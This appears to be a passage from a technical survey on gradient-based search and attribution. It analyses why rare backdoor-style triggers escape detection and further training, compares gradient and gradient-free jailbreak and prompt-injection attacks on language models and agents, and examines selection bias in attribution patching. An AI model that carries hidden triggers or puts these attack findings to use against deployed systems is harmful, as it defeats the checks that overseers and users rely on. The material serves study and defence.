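Suppose a ReLU unit D outputs 1 if all 20 input bits are 1, and 0 otherwise, and a model behaves badly when D is 1 and well when it is 0. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs, and the gradient through D is zero on all of them except the one that triggers the bad behaviour (using the convention that ReLU has slope 0 at exactly 0). A gradient-based search therefore gets no direction from D until it has already found that input.

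Most of the remedies for zero gradients also fail here. A loss based on logit differences doesn't help, because the flat part is inside the model. Averaging gradients along a straight line from all zeros to an ordinary input gives zero, because the sum of the bits never exceeds 19. Letting the bits take any value between 0 and 1 makes a random starting point even less likely to have a nonzero gradient, because the gradient is then nonzero only where the sum exceeds 19, which is a fraction 1/20! of the space, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹.

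Random search needs about a million tries on average. After 2²⁰ tries, there is still a 37% chance of having missed the trigger, and reducing that to 5% takes about 3.1 million tries. Flipping one bit at a time and keeping improvements is no better from a typical start, because every flip leaves D at 0. It works only from the 20 inputs that are one bit away from the trigger.

The search is much easier with access to the inside of the model. The pre-activation of D has a slope of 1 with respect to every bit, so a single gradient shows that setting all the bits to 1 maximises it. It is hard to know which unit to examine, but one could maximise the pre-activation of each unit in turn, as in feature visualization.

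If the model computes the condition over several layers, this gradient can fail too. Suppose ten units each check one pair of bits, for example q₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and D = ReLU(q₁ + … + q₁₀ − 9). With all bits at 0, every q is inactive, so D's pre-activation has zero slope, but it still rises by 1 whenever both bits of a pair are set to 1. A search that tries all four settings of each pair and tracks this value finds the trigger in at most 40 runs. A search without gradients can be quick if it can measure partial progress, but no search does better than guessing when the only measurement stays at zero until the whole condition holds.

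A failed search is therefore weak evidence against rare triggers. By the earlier rule of 3/n, a million random inputs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3 in a million. Someone who knows the trigger can produce it on the first attempt, however rare it is in ordinary use.

Further training may not remove the behaviour either, because the detector, like any inactive unit, gets no gradient on inputs that don't trigger it. Training on adversarial examples helps only if the search has found the trigger or something close enough to activate the detector.

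### Gradients against other searches on language models

The search space is much larger for text. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) gives a typical vocabulary as about 100,000 tokens, so there are about 10¹⁵ possible three-token phrases and 10¹²⁵ possible 25-token passages. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), described earlier, uses gradients to decide which token swaps to try. Several recent evaluations have tested whether the gradients help.

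The cleanest comparisons remove the gradient and keep the rest of the search the same. *May I have your Attention?* found no significant advantage for GCG over an unguided greedy search with the same starting point and the same number of steps and candidates. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) compared GCG with random local changes at equal compute on Llama 2 7B and found a difference within the margin of error.

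In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) studied attacks on agents, which are language models that use tools such as email. Prompt injection hides instructions in material the agent reads, and an attack counts as successful only if the agent carries out the unauthorised action. Replacing GCG's gradient-guided proposals with random ones did not lower the success rate. They also tested a search in which another language model writes and revises the injected text using only the agent's responses.

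| Comparison | Target | Success with gradients | Success without gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurlanov and colleagues, equal compute | Llama 2 7B | 45% ± 5 | 42% ± 4 |
| Hofer and colleagues, random token proposals | Qwen3-4B, two of four task areas | about 25% | about 33% |
| Hofer and colleagues, text written by GPT-5 | Qwen3-4B, all four task areas | 24% | 45% |

The comparison in the last row also reflects what GPT-5 has learned about persuading language models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of gradients. When the weaker GPT-5-mini wrote a single text to work across many tasks, success fell from 45% to 11%, well below GCG's 24%. With text tailored to each task, GPT-5-mini still reached 37%, compared with 23% for GCG.

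Gradients do carry some information about which tokens will help. When Cardoso and colleagues drew replacement tokens uniformly from the whole vocabulary, the helpful ones were more common among those that the gradient ranked well. This benefit may be too small to notice in a search that already tests hundreds of candidates per step. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) reports that a search guided by predicted gradients did substantially better than random text. But its random baseline tried one text per prompt without searching, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the gradients.

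None of these comparisons measured how often the gradient was zero, and Hofer and colleagues suspect that the loss is noisy and irregular. The targets were also small open models, so it is unclear whether gradients would help more on the largest ones.

Gradient search on text can still succeed. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (*The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025) tested 12 defences for language models, choosing the attack they thought most likely to work against each. Against one defence, which adds an optimised safety prompt, a gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time and a reinforcement learning attack 98%. But they call current gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable" and generally recommend methods that work directly with text.

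The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the 12 defences, and Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of them. They chose each attack to suit the defence, so these figures can't be used to rank the methods. On a subset of cases, they compared an automated, gradient-free search with the more than 500 entrants in a competition. The search succeeded in 69% of these cases, while the entrants collectively succeeded in all of them. Many people trying different ideas have an advantage over one algorithm, but the automated search alone would have missed almost a third of the failures that people found.

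## Selection bias from gradient screening and ways to correct it

Researchers usually rank components with a gradient-based method and test only the highest-ranked ones exactly, for example by activation patching. This exposes false positives but not false negatives, which biases the final list of components.

### What exact testing leaves out

Suppose a model has 10,000 components, 100 of them important, and a researcher tests the 500 with the highest estimates. The tests show that 85 are important and the other 415 are false positives. The 85 all have large measured effects, but 15 important components were never tested, and the researcher can't detect this from the 500 test results.

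A small random check of the rejected components is a weak safeguard. If the researcher tests 300 of the 9,500, the probability of finding none of the 15 is about (1 − 300/9,500)¹⁵, or 62%. By the earlier rule of 3/n, finding nothing in 300 tests is compatible with up to 1% of the rejected components being important, which is 95 components, more than the list contains. The researcher would need about 1,700 random tests for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 15, and about 9,100 for an even chance of finding them all.

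Zhang and Wang give an example from GPT-2 on the indirect-object task. One attention head, which detects repeated tokens, has the seventh-largest true effect of 144 heads. Attribution patching underestimates this effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks the head 27th. A researcher who tested only the 20 top-ranked heads would have found 19 of the 20 most important heads and missed this one.

In some settings the ranking is close to useless. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared gradient estimates with the measured effects of ablating each of the six layers of Pythia-70m, a small language model (ablating here means replacing an activation with its average). The correlation was 0.05, and the estimates were 10 to 100 times too small. Integrated gradients with 32 points reached a correlation of 0.98, which suggests that the problem was relying on a single slope. But computing 32 gradients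 per layer saves no computation, because one run with the layer ablated gives the exact answer.

The choice of metric probably explains much of this failure. McCann measured the change in the training loss on ordinary text. Moving a layer's output slightly toward its average is equivalent to slightly changing the layer's last weights and biases, and training has set those so that small changes barely affect the average loss. This argument doesn't apply to the difference between two answers on a chosen prompt, which training hasn't minimised. The test was also small, with six layers and about 1,000 tokens.

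### Patching many rejected components at once

Kramár and colleagues offer a way to check the rejected components without testing each one. They set aside the highest-ranked components, 1,024 in their main example, and draw a random subset of the rest, including each component with a small probability p. They patch the whole subset in one run, then repeat this with new subsets. The estimated effect of component n is

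(average effect of the subsets with n) − (average effect of the subsets without n)

If effects simply add up, the other components average out, and every run provides information about every component.

A statistical test turns these estimates into an upper bound on the effects that the screening missed. For each component that the screening rejected, the test checks whether the data rule out a true effect of at least θ. The bound is the smallest θ that the data rule out for every rejected component. Testing thousands of components doesn't make the bound less trustworthy, because it is wrong only if the test fails on the component with the largest effect.

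In the example, suppose that all 9,500 rejected components have small effects, typically 0.01 in either direction. With p = 1%, a subset contains about 95 of them, and their effects add up to a random total of about 0.1. After 3,000 runs, each component has been in about 30 subsets, so its estimate has a standard error of about 0.02. The bound is then roughly 0.12 with 99% confidence. This takes a third of the runs needed to test every component, but it doesn't rule out a missed component with an effect of 0.05.

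In one case that Kramár and colleagues plotted, the bound fell fairly early to the size of the largest effect AtP* had missed. In another, which had no large miss, the bound kept falling as they added runs. The method is especially efficient for a behaviour that spans many prompts, because every run can use a different pair of prompts.

Cancellation weakens the test, because two components with effects of +1 and −1 produce no change in a subset that contains both. Random subsets reduce this problem. At p = 1%, the second component is in only 1% of the subsets that contain the first, and in 1% of those that don't, so cancellation adds noise, which loosens the bound but doesn't bias it. Kramár and colleagues also tried patching fixed blocks of components and then testing the members of whichever blocks had the largest effects. This is riskier, because a block that contains both the +1 and the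 −1 component shows no effect every time.

Interactions are worse than cancellation because they do bias the estimate. Let σ(n, n′) be the amount by which patching n and n′ together differs from the sum of their separate effects. For pairwise interactions, the estimate averages

I(n) + p · Σ σ(n, n′)

where I(n) is the true effect of patching n alone. If I(n) is 1 and the interactions add up to −50, the estimate at p = 1% averages only 0.5. More runs would make this wrong value more precise. A smaller p reduces the bias, but then each component appears in fewer subsets.

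The bound also does not cover joint effects. If two components back each other up, patching either one alone has no effect, but patching both has an effect of 1. At p = 1%, each gets an estimate of 0.01, correctly indicating that neither matters alone.

Ablating random subsets of components can also replace the gradient ranking. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, set a random 5 or 10% of a network's components to zero, record the output and repeat. They then fit a linear regression that predicts the output from which components were zeroed, and its coefficients are the components' scores. If either of two redundant components is enough to raise the output by 1, each gets a score of about 0.1 when 10% are zeroed, because the other is zeroed a tenth of the time.

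On three image classifiers, these scores predicted the effect of removing new subsets better than gradient-based scores did. They also beat scores from removing each component individually, so the exact effect of removing one component isn't always the best guide to the effect of removing several. But the method, COAR, used 50,000 runs for a network with 2,306 components and 200,000 for one with 82,944. Removing each component once would have taken fewer runs in both cases, so COAR offers a different measure of importance but doesn't save runs.

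### Adding curvature to the estimate

Zhang and Wang instead try to improve the estimates before anyone chooses what to test. As described earlier, they split the error of attribution patching into a curvature term, ½δᵀHδ, and a remainder. If the curvature changes at a rate of at most L along the path from a to a + δ, the remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/6. For small changes, the curvature term is therefore most of the error, and adding it gives a better estimate:

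corrected estimate = ∇M · δ + ½δᵀHδ

For an activation with 1,000 numbers, the matrix H has a million entries, but the correction needs only the product Hδ. The software calculates Hδ by taking the dot product of the gradient and δ, then differentiating the result. On Pythia-410M, this took 2.8 times as long as plain attribution patching.

The same quantity gives a reliability score:

R = |½δᵀHδ| / |∇M · δ|

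Curvature barely changes the estimate when the score is near 0, but when the score is near 1, the correction is as large as the estimate and could reverse its sign. The misranked GPT-2 head had a score of 1.32. Correction raised its estimated effect from 0.174 to 0.404, still below the true effect of 0.765, and moved the head from 27th to 12th.

Across 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much. Because the score already includes the correction, flagging a component takes as much compute as correcting it. Flagging saves compute only if researchers use it to choose which components need a more demanding method, such as an exact test.

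One such option is a multi-step version, which divides the change into K equal parts and calculates a new gradient and curvature at the start of each. The bound on the remainder then shrinks in proportion to 1/K². The next table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
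|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-2, later years | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | – |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | – |

The one-step correction usually helps, but it more than doubled the error on Pythia-410M, where the activation changed too much for the curvature at the starting point to give a good estimate. The errors on factual prompts stay large with every method. This is odd, because the five-step correction and this version of integrated gradients, which changes one head at a time, should both approach the true effect as the number of steps grows. But on Pythia-410M, integrated gradients had an error of 18.5% with 35 points, slightly more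 than with 10, so some of the remaining error probably isn't caused by using too few steps.

Better estimates improved the choice of components. On the later-years task in GPT-2, attribution patching identified 70% of the five most important heads on average, while the five-step correction identified 83%. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, circuits from the five-step correction beat those from EAP-IG in five of six settings.

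### Flat regions defeat a single correction

Curvature doesn't help when both it and the slope are 0 at the starting point. This is the case for F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, so the one-step correction predicts that lowering x to 0 leaves F unchanged, when F actually falls from 1 to 0.

With five sub-steps of length 0.4, the method takes slopes at 2, 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4. These slopes are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the estimate is −0.8. The curvature is zero at all five points, so the improvement comes entirely from taking gradients on the other side of the kink, as integrated gradients does.

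Since Zhang and Wang's error bounds don't hold across a kink, the error here shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/K instead of 1/K², and even 20 sub-steps give only −0.9. GELU, SiLU and softmax are smooth enough for the bounds, but one step can still fail if it starts deep in a flat region:

| Function and change | Gradient estimate | One-step correction | Five-step correction | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
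| F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), x from 2 to 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | −1 |
| f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), x from 1 to 0 | −0.034 | −0.118 | −0.867 | −0.993 |
| GELU(z), z from −5 to 1 | −0.00004 | −0.0007 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

The reliability score does better than the correction here. It is about 2.5 for f and 14 for GELU, high enough to flag both. For F it is 0 divided by 0, but Zhang and Wang treat the score as infinite whenever the gradient estimate is 0, so F gets a flag too. Following up these flags with an exact test will reveal all three effects, whereas the one-step correction will miss most of each.

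In the multi-step version, five sub-steps take ten backward passes per head by Zhang and Wang's count, whereas testing a head exactly takes one forward pass. The correction can therefore save compute only if many components share the same passes. But if all components change together, the product Hδ includes their interactions, so the result is no longer the effect of one component alone.

### Local and downstream errors

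Zhang and Wang argue that a simpler correction, using only the curvature of a neuron's own activation function, f″(z), can't work because most of the error arises as the change passes through later layers. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times this local curvature, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting estimates with the local curvature produced errors above 750%, far worse than leaving them uncorrected.

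These figures may overstate the case against local corrections. By the chain rule, the curvature of the output M with respect to a neuron's pre-activation z is

d²M/dz² = f″(z) · ∂M/∂a + f′(z)² · ∂²M/∂a²

The first term, the local contribution, includes ∂M/∂a, the neuron's influence on the output. Zhang and Wang write their local estimate as ½f″(z)δ², without that factor, so some of the mismatch could come from differences in how strongly neurons influence the output rather than from downstream curvature.

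In their own measurements on Pythia-410M, the median error of attribution patching was 35.2% for neurons measured before the activation function and 4.3% for neurons measured after it. In Pythia-2.8B, the figures were 35.4% and 6.2%. The two measurements differ mainly by the neuron's own nonlinearity, so that is probably the main source of the larger error. Measuring neurons after the activation function, as Kramár and colleagues do, avoids most of this error without second derivatives.

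An attention head's output goes directly into later layers, so the error has to come from those layers. In a separate comparison on Pythia-410M, the curvature correction reduced this error from 4.4% to 1.0%, while AtP* reduced it only to 2.9%. The comparison doesn't cover queries and keys, where AtP*'s softmax correction applies.

### Learning from a few exact measurements

An exact test also shows how far off the gradient estimate was for that component. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses these errors to correct the estimates for untested components. Its method, Guided-AP, makes 256 exact measurements in a layer of Gemma-2-9B that has 14,336 neurons. It sorts the neurons by the size of their estimates, divides them into eight equal groups and measures eight neurons from each. It then adds the median error of these 64 neurons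 to the estimate of every unmeasured neuron. It uses the other 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates.

Guided-AP reduced the average error by 17% on indirect objects, 20% on subject-verb agreement and 26% on facts, compared with spending the same running time testing only the highest-ranked neurons. On Qwen3-32B, the reductions were 14 to 18%.

A control experiment measured the selection bias directly. It also used 256 exact measurements, but spent them all on the highest-ranked neurons and took the median error from those. The table shows the average error relative to testing the top neurons and correcting nothing else:

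| Task | Test the top 256 | Also correct the rest by the top neurons' median error | Guided-AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 1.00 | 1.93 | 0.83 |
| Facts | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 1.00 | 1.80 | 0.81 |

Using the top neurons' errors to adjust the other estimates made those estimates worse in eight of nine combinations of model and task, and nearly doubled their error in two of the three shown here. A researcher who judges attribution patching by its accuracy on the tested components is therefore relying on an unrepresentative sample.

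Guided-AP reduces the average error, but it isn't a good way to find individual false negatives. If five unmeasured neurons have errors of 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.9, adding 0.03 to every estimate lowers the total error from 1.02 to 0.89, but the last neuron is still off by 0.87 and hardly moves up the ranking. In the experiments on Gemma, testing the top neurons already found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so few important misses were left for Guided-AP to correct. Plain attribution patching was also accurate on these tasks, with a total error of less than 2% of the total effect.

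The method works only if most of the unmeasured errors have the same sign. Zhang and colleagues prove that its gain equals the benefit of the best possible shift, minus the losses from estimating that shift imperfectly and from testing fewer top-ranked neurons. If the errors are evenly spread around zero, the best shift is close to zero and the method does worse than ordinary testing.

A second version corrects estimates on new prompts using errors measured on earlier ones. Each head's average error was calculated from 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads on 50 prompts, then added to that head's average estimate on 100 new prompts. On factual prompts, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% in one Qwen model and 79% in another, without any exact measurements on the new prompts. The method is projected to save more work than the initial measurements require only after roughly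 500 to 2,700 prompts.

On indirect objects, the same procedure increased the error in Qwen2.5-7B by 52%. The researchers suspect selection bias, because they used the 1,600 measurements on the heads with the largest estimates on each prompt. Suppose a head's error is 0.5 on the 10% of prompts where its estimate is large and −0.1 on the rest, so its average error is −0.04. A correction based only on the first kind of prompt would be 0.5, which would increase the size of the average error from 0.04 to 0.54.

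Choosing which heads to measure by their gradient estimates also meant that only 10 to 28% of heads were measured, depending on the model and task. If a head's gradient estimate is too low on every prompt, it would never be corrected.

The experiments also suggest that the curvature correction may not be practical for neurons. Correcting 256 neurons in four sub-steps took about 132 seconds per layer, while measuring all 14,336 neurons exactly took 53 to 125 seconds and Guided-AP took 1 to 3 seconds. When exact tests are this fast, the simplest way to remove selection bias is to test every neuron in the layers of interest.

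### What a gradient-built catalogue contains

If false negatives were a random sample of the important components, a catalogue built by gradient screening would be incomplete but still representative. The known causes of error suggest that they aren't. Screening favours components that are active on the chosen prompts, whose effects pass through steep parts of later functions, and that have no backup. The table separates what researchers have measured about the others from what is only an inference:

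| Underrepresented components | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys of saturated heads | Many had large effects but low ranks on one prompt in Pythia-12B | Circuits found by gradients on other tasks lack them too |
| Neurons whose effects nearly cancel | A few clear cases in the same model | Such neurons are rare but may be important |
| Redundant components | Removing two attention scores together often had more effect than the sum of removing each | Catalogues contain too few backups |
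| Inactive features that others suppress | Case studies such as the "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Many similar mechanisms remain unknown |
| Concepts lost to dead features | One protein-model dictionary missed at least 54 of 187 known concepts | Analyses based on such dictionaries understate what models represent |

Exact tests of individual components would also miss the last three kinds. A redundant component really has no effect when tested alone, a suppressed feature is already off, and a concept that the dictionary lacks isn't on the list of things to test. The catalogue's bias therefore comes partly from testing components one at a time and from the dictionary, as well as from gradients.

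Correcting for one kind of omission can increase another kind of error. GIM, which is designed to credit redundant components, estimated the effects of individual heads less accurately than plain attribution patching on 12 of the 13 tasks where Zhang and Wang compared them. A backup component can have little effect alone but matter in combination with others, so a ranking by individual effect should place it lower than a ranking by combined effect.

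Averaging over prompts can also hide components that matter on only a few of them. Kramár and colleagues noticed a few components that had a large effect on only one kind of prompt, such as those with a particular name. If a component has an effect of 1 on 1% of prompts and none on the rest, its average effect is 0.01, so it will be missing from a catalogue of average effects even if every measurement is exact.

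In most tests, gradient screening misses only a small minority of components. When Kramár and colleagues looked for 90% of the most important components instead of all of them, the false negatives of AtP* mattered much less. Zhang and Wang found a correlation of at least 0.9996 between plain attribution patching and the true effects for SAE features in two layers of GPT-2. That test covered only features with a measurable effect on one task, so it doesn't address concepts missing from the SAE's dictionary.

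Even a small share of misses can distort the catalogue if they are all of one kind. Suppose 20 of the 100 important components in the first example are keys of saturated heads, and all 15 misses are among them. The catalogue then contains 5 such keys and 80 other components. The keys' share falls from 20% to 6%, and a reader could conclude that this model's behaviour hardly depends on where its heads attend.

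Knowing the likely cause of the misses also makes them easier to find. The forward pass already shows which heads have nearly all their attention on one token. If the 15 missing keys are among 1,000 rejected keys in such heads, 300 random tests within that group have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one. The chance is 38% if the same number of tests is spread randomly across all 9,500 rejected components. This works only for causes the researcher has thought of, so some tests should still go to components drawn at random from the whole rejected set.
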